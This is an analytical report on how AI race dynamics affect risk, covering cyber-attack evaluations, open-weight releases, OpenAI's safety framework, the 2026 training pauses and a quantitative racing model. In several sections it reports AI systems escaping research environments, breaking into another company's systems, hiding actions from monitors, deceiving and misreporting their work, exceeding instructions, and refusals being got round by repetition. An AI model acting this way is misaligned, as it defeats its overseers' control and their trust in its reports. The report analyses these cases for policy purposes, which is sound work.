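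The buffer affects how much damage a frontier push does. Suppose a leader reaches a dangerous capability three months early and followers are still six months behind. Wide availability also comes three months early, with the buffer unchanged. A security team that starts work when it sees the capability has as much time as before, but a hospital that replaces its old computers on a fixed schedule loses three months. If a follower instead publishes an equivalent open-weight model two months after the leader, the buffer shrinks to two months, and both the team and the hospital have less time.

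### A simulated attack in 2026

One AISI test gives a rough measure of the buffer. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and finished an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

Mythos Preview's cyber skill jumped in April 2026, while Anthropic was withholding the model from general release. OpenAI made GPT-5.5, whose cyber skill also jumped that month, available to paying developers on 23 April. Within weeks of Mythos Preview's jump, many more people could therefore use a broadly comparable capability, with OpenAI's safeguards in place.

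In July, Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack once in 10 attempts, TechInformed reports. Four publicly available closed models had already completed it. Moonshot had said it would publish K3's weights by 27 July, and it later published them. On this test, an open-weight model that could finish at least occasionally came less than four months after the first jump.

That probably understates how long it took an open model to become equally good. The difference between one success in 10 and three in 10 could easily be chance, but K3 also completed only 17 steps on average, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview. The leading American models had reached 28.5 by then. GLM-5.2, the best open model a month earlier, averaged 11. The later steps are harder, so K3 was further behind than the step counts suggest.

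The simulation also has no human defenders and doesn't penalize models for setting off alarms. The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directed it and gave it initial access. This would be a greater threat to a small business with old software than to a bank with a security team.

### Why an open-weight release is different

When a closed follower catches up, one more company has to safeguard a dangerous capability, but it still controls access. OpenAI can watch for misuse of GPT-5.5, block dangerous requests, ban users and withdraw the model. These controls can fail, as Fable 5's did, but the US government could then order Anthropic to suspend access. Neither a developer nor a government can suspend access to a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

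Open-weight developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests. Users who run the model themselves can remove the refusals, but they may not need to. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of 10 tasks that involved building a working attack. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

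A hypothetical calculation shows why permanence matters. Suppose each person with unrestricted access to a model adds one in a million to the monthly chance of catastrophe. A closed model has a million users, and its safeguards stop 99 percent of dangerous attempts, so the risk is 1 percent a month. An open model has only 10,000 users but no effective safeguards, so its risk is also 1 percent a month. If the closed developer fixes the problem after three months, the total chance of catastrophe is 3 percent. If copies of the open model remain dangerous for two years, until society has adapted, the total is 21 percent.

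Low prices may attract more users. At advertised prices, one long attempt at an AISI network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far in each attempt, and repeating a failed attack doesn't help if the model lacks a necessary skill. But the price difference could matter to a criminal who wants to try the same attack on hundreds of companies.

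Even a successful security fix can create a short period of danger. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on the Firefox browser using security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A software company can shorten that period by sending out updates sooner, but many organisations install them slowly.

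Open weights also help defenders. Organisations can run an open model without sending confidential data to another company, and safety researchers can examine its parameters. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, arguing that a system which stops one attack can then stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

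The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks covers certain closed models but reportedly not open-weight ones. If that remains the case, officials may review a dangerous capability when it first appears in a closed model but have no equivalent review before someone permanently releases it in an open-weight model.

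## What have developers done when a rival moved ahead or caught up?

After each of three releases, a rival told its staff or the public that it would move faster. The releases were OpenAI's ChatGPT in November 2022, DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025. There is less evidence about whether developers became less careful, and some of the best comes from reports about OpenAI's testing and from its own safety rules.

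### ChatGPT and Google

ChatGPT's novelty was that it was a free, simple product, and millions of people soon started using it. It contained little new capability. OpenAI built it from a model that had finished training early in 2022, and developers could already pay to use closely related models. Google had its own chatbot, LaMDA, which it had not released to the general public. ChatGPT therefore barely moved the public frontier, and it didn't help OpenAI catch up with a rival either.

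Google's managers responded to ChatGPT by declaring a "code red" and moving teams to work on AI, The New York Times reported in December 2022. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT came out, and opened it to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Google could move quickly because it already had a language model, LaMDA, and Bard first ran on a small version of it. The launch is therefore weak evidence of whether Google's research sped up. The merger of its two main AI laboratories that April is better evidence of a lasting change.

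This case has the clearest signs of reduced care of the three. In January 2023 the New York Times described an internal presentation that proposed a faster route through Google's product reviews and said the company would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that the manager responsible for AI governance had overruled reviewers who thought Bard wasn't ready. She said she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior executives, who approved a limited experimental launch. Bard could mislead people and embarrass Google, but it couldn't cause a catastrophe. The episode matters mainly if the faster reviews became a habit, which was Riggs's worry about OpenAI.

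Google faced pressure from Microsoft as well as from ChatGPT. Microsoft had started work on a new version of its Bing search engine, using an OpenAI model, before ChatGPT's release, and announced it the day after Google announced Bard. Even without ChatGPT, Google would probably have faced a rival chatbot in search, its most profitable market, by early 2023.

### DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and published the weights. R1 was a gap-closing release that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and coding. OpenAI had already announced a better model, o3, but had not released it.

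A week after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote on X that it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that "we will pull up some releases". Executives seldom say so openly that a rival has changed their release schedule. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, eleven days after R1.

But OpenAI had said on 20 December that o3-mini would come out around the end of January, and Altman had confirmed three days before R1 that it was a couple of weeks away. The model came out on time. The full o3, which OpenAI had said would follow shortly afterwards, didn't come out until 16 April. So although o3-mini came out soon after R1, its release may not have been a reaction to R1.

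Deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, is a better candidate for a release that OpenAI moved to an earlier date. It came out on 2 February, and OpenAI published the system card 23 days later. The delay suggests that OpenAI hurried, but it doesn't show that the tests were late. OpenAI first offered the tool only to subscribers on its most expensive plan, and it published the card when it extended access to others.

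### Gemini 3 and OpenAI

Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, closed Google's gap to OpenAI and pushed the frontier up by almost 3 points on Epoch AI's index. On 1 December, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company faced a "code red" and had to improve ChatGPT. According to press reports of his memo, OpenAI would delay work on advertising and on health and shopping features. The Wall Street Journal later reported that he also wanted to suspend side projects such as Sora for eight weeks.

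This fits Riggs's guess that if OpenAI were in a hurry, it would take people from business products or Sora before taking them from safety research. The published accounts of the memo don't mention cuts to safety work, but a leaked memo about ChatGPT might not have mentioned them even if there were some.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3. That is too little time to train and test a leading model. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, said the company had worked on GPT-5.2 for many months and that the code red had helped but wasn't the reason for releasing it that week. She had an interest in making the release look unhurried, but the months of work are hard to dispute. At most, Gemini 3 probably changed how OpenAI finished the model and moved its release by a few weeks.

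| Release | Kind | Main response | Evidence of less care | What else could explain the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | New product with little new capability | Google announced Bard after 68 days | Reports of faster reviews and an overruled risk assessment | Microsoft was already preparing its own chatbot |
| DeepSeek R1, 20 January 2025 | Gap-closing, with open weights | OpenAI promised earlier releases and launched o3-mini after 11 days | System card for deep research came 23 days late | OpenAI had already scheduled o3-mini for the end of January |
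| Gemini 3, 18 November 2025 | Closed a gap and pushed the frontier | OpenAI declared a "code red" after 13 days and released GPT-5.2 after 23 | None in the main press reports | OpenAI had worked on GPT-5.2 for months |

In these three cases, rivals didn't react most strongly to the biggest advance. ChatGPT added the least capability and seems to have changed a rival's behaviour the most. The threat to a rival's business fits the reactions better, since ChatGPT endangered Google's search engine and Gemini 3 endangered ChatGPT. If that explanation is right, an impressive model that only a few researchers can use would provoke less of a race than a modest one with a popular app. However, these cases are well known because somebody reacted, and a fair sample would include the many releases that rivals ignored.

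### Shorter testing at OpenAI

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the tests had become less thorough, with fewer resources and less time for reducing risks. Testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week by 2025, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester told the Financial Times that OpenAI should be getting more cautious as its models improved.

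This is the most direct evidence that a leading developer reduced a precaution during close competition, but it is weaker evidence of what caused the reduction. All these accounts rely on one investigation. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) mentions DeepSeek and other developers of open-weight models, whereas City AM names Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. None of the accounts describes a meeting or memo in which OpenAI decided to shorten its tests because of a particular release.

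Four days after the report, OpenAI gave a different reason for changing its methods. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks from AI, says that advances in reasoning allow it to improve its models more often and with less training. OpenAI therefore wants automated tests that can keep up, along with occasional slower investigations by experts. It also expects most releases to reuse safeguards it has already tested.

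A small update to a model that experts have examined for months needs less testing than GPT-4 did, and a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight. But automated tests look only for dangers that someone has thought of in advance, while a person who spends weeks with a model may discover others. OpenAI may also be releasing models more often because Google does, and testing each one for less time as a result. In that case, competition is partly responsible for the shorter tests, even though nobody set out to cut corners.

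### The clause about careless rivals

The same framework says what OpenAI may do if a rival is less careful. It requires safeguards before release once a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability. In biology, for example, this means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known biological threat. If another developer builds or releases such a system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

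- OpenAI judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It acknowledges the change publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning is that a safeguard does less good when people can easily get the blocked help elsewhere. If a terrorist can download a model that explains how to make a pathogen, a refusal from ChatGPT won't stop him. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

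Suppose three developers block 99, 90 and 60 percent of dangerous requests. Under the third condition alone, the most careful developer could fall to 61 percent and let through 39 dangerous requests in every hundred instead of one. If the second developer had the same clause, it could do the same. They couldn't keep undercutting each other, because neither could drop below the least careful developer, but that developer's level would become the minimum for both.

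The first condition is supposed to prevent such a large drop, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition. Several developers' changes could also add a lot of risk together, even if each developer correctly judges that its own change adds little.

A rival can trigger the clause with a release that only closes the gap. An open-weight release is especially likely to qualify because users can remove its safeguards. If a capability spreads to a careless developer, a careful one could then relax its own safeguards in response, which turns a spread effect into a race effect. Anthropic's scaling policy, as first published, ruled out relaxing safeguards for this kind of reason.

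OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's framework doesn't require the company to say so publicly each time this affects a decision. A rival's release could therefore make safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI using the clause.

The clause still seemed to be in force in September 2026. It was in OpenAI's online announcement of the framework in June, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified a new model under the framework and linked to the same announcement. But OpenAI had said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Later in September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers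 should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It said a framework to codify this was still in progress. The clause may not survive the rewrite, and OpenAI is not known to have used it.

### The pauses of 2026

Close competition does not always make developers hurry. In 2026, the leading American companies were only a few months apart, yet both OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their work. The table lists the main cases.

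| When | Developer | What it held back | For how long | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | RL training of models meant for release | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face and Astra's hacking ability |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | The same |
| September | OpenAI | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | A research model had reached the internet |
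| October | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | The model exceeded its instructions and misreported its work |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | Higher safety and security standards |

The August pause followed the attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new security rules caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it monitors. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, said that people could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements,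 however long that took.

OpenAI had partly committed itself in advance. Its 2025 framework says that if a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached that level, so a rule it had written sixteen months earlier favoured stopping, even though OpenAI could lose ground to rivals. This is some evidence that such rules can restrain a company in a tight race, though the attack on Hugging Face might have been enough to restrain OpenAI without them.

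In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research environments. The agents escaped to the live internet through software flaws that nobody had known about. OpenAI fixed the problems and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

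OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the more striking one, because the company had a finished product to sell. The model was due to be released in October as part of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In tests, it was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond what its instructions authorised without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything to do with safety involves a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

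Still, cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was probably not a large commercial sacrifice. An agent that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes what it did is a bad product, and a business customer might refuse to use it even if it posed no wider danger. OpenAI also had other new models to sell. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the cancellation. OpenAI therefore released some models while it had stopped training others. A harder test of restraint would be whether a developer holds back a model that customers want, that rivals can't match, and that is dangerous only to third parties.

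### Did rivals slow down too?

No competitor is publicly known to have slowed down in September because OpenAI had. By late 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, Google had released Gemini 4 Carbon, and OpenAI had replaced the shelved model with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's 11-day pause was too short to give anyone a clear advantage, so its rivals' behaviour doesn't show what they would do if a leading developer stopped for six months.

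OpenAI says its pause hurt it competitively. In a post at the end of November, Altman and Brockman, the company's president, cited the pause as an example of a safety decision that OpenAI had to make without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They argued that common standards would keep careful developers from losing out, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. About ten days earlier, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had presented the pause and the shelved model as examples of how the company was pacing its releases.

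On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had also decided on a delay, moving the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January. He said that no incident, or credible worry about one, had prompted the decision. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Amodei's argument that a six-week delay is substantial when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks is almost as long as a typical record holder stayed on top of Epoch AI's index, which was seven weeks. Anthropic may lose less time than that, because its staff can prepare the run and improve existing models during the delay.

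Mathur also reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from teams that train and run its models, and was now moving more than 100 others. Anthropic evidently thinks many people can make this move, at least into security and monitoring. If they can, a company under pressure might be able to move them back, although Riggs thinks it can't easily turn safety researchers into capabilities researchers.

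Altman and Brockman's post appeared hours after Amodei's. Perhaps the two companies were competing to look responsible, which is roughly what Amodei hopes for from a "race to the top". He says one way it works is that he asks new employees who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He claims those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but suspects that some recruits name a practice only to please their new employer. He also objects that Anthropic's effort to stay in front pushes others to race towards superintelligence, and argues that it could set an example from second place.

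Other evidence from 2026 gives reason to doubt that OpenAI became more careful. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). In October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). Even when a company does pause, then, outsiders may be unable to tell how much safer the pause made it.

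### Why the record doesn't identify a cause

Neither the pauses nor the shorter tests of 2025 show whether a close race makes developers careless, because nobody can observe what the same company would have done without the rival's release. OpenAI might have paused for two months instead of two weeks if it had been a year ahead, and it might have shortened its tests through automation even without competitors.

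Release timing is poor evidence that a developer was reacting to a rival. Developers plan releases months ahead, so a model that comes out three weeks after a rival's may have been scheduled for that date before the rival's release. Close dates are also common by chance when several companies release models regularly. If three rivals each release a major model every 90 days, on unrelated schedules, the chance that at least one of them does so in the 23 days after any given date is 59 percent.

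Developers can also react before a rival releases its model. The Information reported that Altman had warned OpenAI's staff about Google's progress before Gemini 3 came out. If a company speeds up because it expects a rival's model, comparing its behaviour before and after the release will miss most of the effect. New chips or a newly understood training method can also lead several developers to release better models in the same month, even if none of them is reacting to the others.

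Companies' choices about what to disclose also skew the public record. They have more reason to announce a delay for safety than a skipped test. The shorter tests became public because people spoke to a newspaper, while the pauses became public mostly because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to describe them. Companies may also cite safety for a delay they needed anyway, for example because a model was disappointing or chips arrived late.

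### What a proper test would need

A better test would start with the schedules that developers set before they knew about a rival's release. For each model, researchers would need the planned release date and every later change to it, with the date each change was made. They would also need to know which safety tests the developer planned, which it completed, how many hours people spent on them, and whether any manager waived a requirement. Records of how many staff and how much compute went to safety work would show the slower effects that Riggs thought more likely.

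Researchers could use forecasts made before each release to measure how surprising it was, then compare what happened after surprising releases with what happened after expected ones. If forecasters expected a rival to score 150 and it scored 153, developers could have planned for a score of 150 but not for the extra 3 points. To separate reactions to the rival from causes that affect all developers, researchers could compare developers that sell to the same customers as the rival with developers that don't. They would also have to record frontier-pushing and gap-closing releases separately, since the theories make different predictions about them.

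The number of releases would limit what such a study could detect. Suppose release dates usually slip, by amounts with a standard deviation of 20 days, and a rival's surprise release brings them forward by 15 days on average. Researchers would need about 28 releases after surprises and 28 others to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent significance level. Only 18 models led Epoch AI's index between March 2023 and June 2026. The study would have to combine releases from several companies and include smaller ones, or record schedule changes each week.

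Some of these records already exist. OpenAI's framework requires the company to document the reports its Safety Advisory Group receives and the group's decisions. Evaluators working inside the companies could compare such records with internal schedules and publish only the combined results, so no company would have to reveal its planned release dates.

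## Which effect is larger when both are put on one scale?

A release can increase risk by bringing dangerous capabilities forward or by making developers less careful, and either way the cumulative hazard rises. Suppose each month of preparation cuts that hazard by a share d. If a frontier-pushing release brings a dangerous capability forward by m months, it multiplies the cumulative hazard by (1 − d)^(−m). A gap-closing release that changes no dates does equal harm if the loss of care it provokes raises the hazard at every level of capability by

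(1 − d)^(−m) − 1.

In the earlier example, a month of preparation cut the hazard by 3 percent. If the capability arrives three months early, the lost preparation raises the hazard by 1/0.97³ − 1, or 9.6 percent. The gap-closing release does more harm only if developers become careless enough to raise the hazard by more than 9.6 percent.

The starting hazard doesn't appear in the formula, because both effects multiply it. Two people who put the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent and 60 percent can therefore agree on which release is worse, if they agree about d, m and the loss of care. The table shows how large the loss of care has to be, measured as a rise in hazard.

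| Each month of preparation cuts hazard by | One month early | Three months early | Six months early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.0 percent | 3.1 percent | 6.2 percent |
| 3 percent | 3.1 percent | 9.6 percent | 20.1 percent |
| 6 percent | 6.4 percent | 20.4 percent | 45.0 percent |
| 10 percent | 11.1 percent | 37.2 percent | 88.2 percent |

If an extra month of preparation reduces risk very little, carelessness matters more by comparison. The 2022 essay on AI timelines includes a guess that a year of safety research removes about 3 percent of the hazard. At that rate, a three-month advance does no more harm than a loss of care that raises the hazard by 0.8 percent.

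Even a 9.6 percent increase in hazard doesn't take much carelessness. Suppose the cumulative hazard would be 0.4 without safety testing and 0.2 with thorough testing. If competition makes developers lose a tenth of the benefit of testing, the hazard rises from 0.2 to 0.22, or by 10 percent. But that assumes every developer cuts back on testing. If only one of three equally dangerous developers does, it has to raise its own hazard by 29 percent to do as much harm as the three-month advance.

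The 2013 race model implies a strong race effect. At an enmity of 1, a leader whose lead shrinks by about a twelfth, from 0.4 to 0.366, gives up enough safety to match the effect of a three-month advance. But nobody knows how to convert benchmark points into the model's units of capability, and real companies probably don't adjust their precautions to every small change in a rival's position.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* suggests a smaller net effect. In one exploratory analysis, losing one step of lead was associated with a rise in Unsafe choices from 50 to about 57 percent. If hazard rose in proportion, it would increase by 15 percent. But when a follower catches up by one step, the same estimate implies that its Unsafe choices fall by about as much as the leader's rise, so the two together would be hardly more dangerous than before.

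Few people have compared the two effects directly. One forum post, *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, argues that it is more plausible that another company worsens the race to AGI than that Anthropic makes AGI arrive sooner. Its reason is that so few companies are trying to build AGI that each new one makes the race seem more real to other companies and countries. The post gives no figure for either effect.

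### When rivals also speed up

A rival may respond to a gap-closing release by working faster as well as less carefully, which turns part of the race effect into an arrival effect. Suppose the leader brings its next dangerous model forward by one month because a follower has drawn level. The gap-closing release then speeds arrival by two months less than a three-month frontier push does, so a loss of care worth 6.3 percent is enough to make the two equally risky. If the leader brings the model forward by two months, 3.1 percent is enough. If it brings the model forward by three, any loss of care makes the gap-closing release worse.

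A frontier-pushing release can provoke reactions too, and either kind can put a capability into more hands. A fair comparison counts everything a release causes. If c is the rise in hazard from lost care and s is the rise from wider access, a release multiplies the cumulative hazard by

(1 + c + s)(1 − d)^(−m).

The table applies this to three invented releases, with d at 3 percent.

| Release | Months earlier | Lost care | Wider access | Total rise in hazard |
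|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-pushing | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9.6 percent |
| Gap-closing, closed weights | 1 | 4 percent | 1 percent | 8.2 percent |
| Gap-closing, open weights | 1 | 4 percent | 10 percent | 17.5 percent |

The first two are so close that a small change in any input would reverse their order. For example, if the frontier-pushing developer used its longer lead to lower the hazard by 5 percent, its total would fall to 4.1 percent.

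### Gan's model of racing companies

Gan has made the most detailed attempt to put numbers on competitive pressure. He asks how much faster competing companies develop AI than they would under a rule that bound them all. In his model, capability F rises from 0 to 1 over the period described earlier, which ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The hazard is

λ(t) = [h(F) + k(F)Ḟ] e^(−S).

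The first term, h(F), is the state risk of having a model with capability F. The second is the transition risk of training a stronger model, and it grows with the speed of progress, Ḟ. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each extra unit of S divides both risks by about 2.7, and S grows by 0.086 a month at the baseline level of safety research.

Slower development therefore has two opposite effects. Companies reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but they also spend longer at each level. Gan combines them in the value of a month,

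V(x) = H′(x)/τ(x).

Here x is the share of computing power a company spends on capability research, H is the cumulative hazard, and τ is the number of months saved per unit increase in x. When companies spend half their compute on capability research, one more percentage point ends the period 0.11 months sooner and adds about 0.009 to the cumulative hazard. Dividing the added hazard by the months saved gives 0.083 per month.

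The value of a month is 6 percent of the cumulative hazard in Gan's baseline, which is 1.39. If the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent instead of 75, the value of a month falls to 0.017, which is still about 6 percent of the cumulative hazard. Safety knowledge alone would put the value at 8 percent, but the extra time spent with dangerous models cancels some of the benefit. Gan's model therefore belongs in the 6 percent row of the break-even table, where a three-month advance matches a loss of care worth about 20 percent.

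The calibration takes four targets from the AI Futures Project's example: the 18-month period, the number of companies, the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed and the 40 percent chance under regulation. Gan assumes or fits the other inputs. State and transition risk each supply half of the hazard at full speed, and three-quarters of the hazard comes in the second half of the capability range. Companies discount the future by 0.25 percent a month and compete for a prize worth half of the industry's final value. A company that arrives one year before two level rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with one-third when all three are level.

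In this calibration, three racing companies each spend 50 percent of their compute on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets one research share for all three to maximise their combined payoff, each would spend 0.06 percent and they would finish in 69 months, with about a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. That payoff excludes the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. If the rule could delay the finish by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 47 percent.

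### Why do the companies go so fast?

Gan argues that the companies move too fast because they are competing for the prize and because each considers only the danger to its own future, even though speeding up endangers the futures of all three.

Each company increases its research until the value of a month reaches a hurdle, the smallest reduction in hazard for which it would accept another month of delay. Finishing a month sooner is worth 0.25 percent to a company through discounting and 2.5 percent through better odds of winning the prize, for a total of 2.75 percent. Because the company counts only a third of the hazard it adds, its hurdle is three times that total, or about 8.3 percent. Under a common rule, the companies move together and nobody's odds of winning change, so the hurdle is 0.25 percent.

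| What remains | Hurdle, a month | Compute spent on capability research | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and neglect | 8.3 percent | 50 percent | 18 | 75 percent |
| Contest only | 2.75 percent | 3.1 percent | 37 | 33 percent |
| Neglect only | 0.75 percent | 0.33 percent | 55 | 12 percent |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25 percent | 0.06 percent | 69 | 6 percent |

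If Gan removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent. That is 91 percent of the reduction that a common rule achieves. If he removes the neglect first, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the reduction. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. Neglect triples whatever a company gains from speed, so it adds much risk only when there is a prize to win. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the reduction.

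When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the reduction if Gan removes it first and 20 percent if he removes it second. The average is 44 percent, so neglect becomes the larger cause.

Gan's split concerns the motives for speed and doesn't compare frontier-pushing releases with gap-closing ones. The model contains no releases, since each company chooses one research share for the whole period and all the companies start level. The contest's large share also doesn't mean that the race effect is larger than the arrival effect, because the contest raises the risk by making capabilities arrive earlier. Every company keeps safety research at 5 percent of its compute, so the model can't show how much risk competition adds by making companies less careful.

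### More companies, shared findings and restraint by one

Adding companies is the model's closest equivalent to a gap-closing release. Two companies spend 11 percent of their compute on capability research, take 27.7 months and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. A third, equally capable company raises the share to 50 percent and the chance to 75 percent. With four or five companies, the share reaches its maximum of 95 percent and the chance of catastrophe is 81 percent.

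In this model, going from two companies to three brings the end forward by almost ten months and raises the cumulative hazard by about 84 percent. A frontier-pushing release would have to cause a lasting advance of roughly ten months to do as much harm. But this comparison assumes the third company fully catches up with the leaders. Most gap-closing releases have a much smaller effect, and some come from companies already in the race.

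These figures hold the industry's total hazard constant at any given research share, however many companies there are. If each new company adds its own hazard instead, companies may race less hard once there are more than three, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five companies. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting an industry among more companies also makes them less careful, an effect that Gan's model rules out.

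Full sharing of findings has the opposite effect. If every company published its capability research immediately, they would all work from the same frontier and none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each company's research would also advance the whole industry's frontier, so the company would weigh all the hazard its research added against its own gain from finishing sooner. As a result, the companies would slow to the pace of the common rule.

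This result does not support publishing the weights of one finished AI model, because it requires every company to share everything immediately. A company that delays publishing gets a head start, and private research brings back part of the contest. The model behind the result also leaves out foreign rivals, who would get the published findings, and misuse, since the catastrophe it considers comes from misaligned AI.

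Restraint by one company reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If one company cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent of compute, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would bring. If one company cuts to 10 percent, the chance falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do.

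Even this modest response depends on the size of the prize. When a company cuts back slightly, its rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of a company's value and speed up if it is small. In Gan's baseline, the prize is exactly at the boundary between the two, so rivals don't respond to a small cut at all.

Extra safety work also leads companies to race faster, which offsets part of its benefit. If every company raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its compute, capability research would rise from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent, but the same safety work under a common rule would lower it to 4.1 percent. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, to do little to slow development. It commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't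 limit how fast they develop.

### How reliable are Gan's numbers?

Gan calls the calibration illustrative. He estimates how fast safety research works by treating the AI Futures Project's 40 percent figure as the result of a 12-month pause, which is not what the project was estimating.

He also assumes that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, then sets the strength of the contest so that they choose this share. Discounting and neglect explain little of the resulting speed, so the contest has to explain the rest. Its large role is therefore partly a result of the calibration.

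For some inputs, companies would not choose 50 percent however strong the contest. This happens when the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, when state risk makes up more than about 79 percent of the hazard, or when the chance of catastrophe after the pause is above about 49 percent. It also happens when the chance at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, because a month of delay is then worth so little that discounting and neglect alone would make companies race at least as fast as Gan assumes.

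That last limit matters because Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 percent. He replies that his figure should be higher than a general estimate because it assumes a full-speed race. That is reasonable, but someone who thinks even a full-speed race carries only a 10 percent risk can't use his model to blame the contest.

The common rule's result of 6 percent needs particular caution because it assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months, growing about 2,900-fold over 69 months. By the end, 0.06 percent of that compute is more than all the companies had at the start. Investors might not pay for that growth if progress almost stopped.

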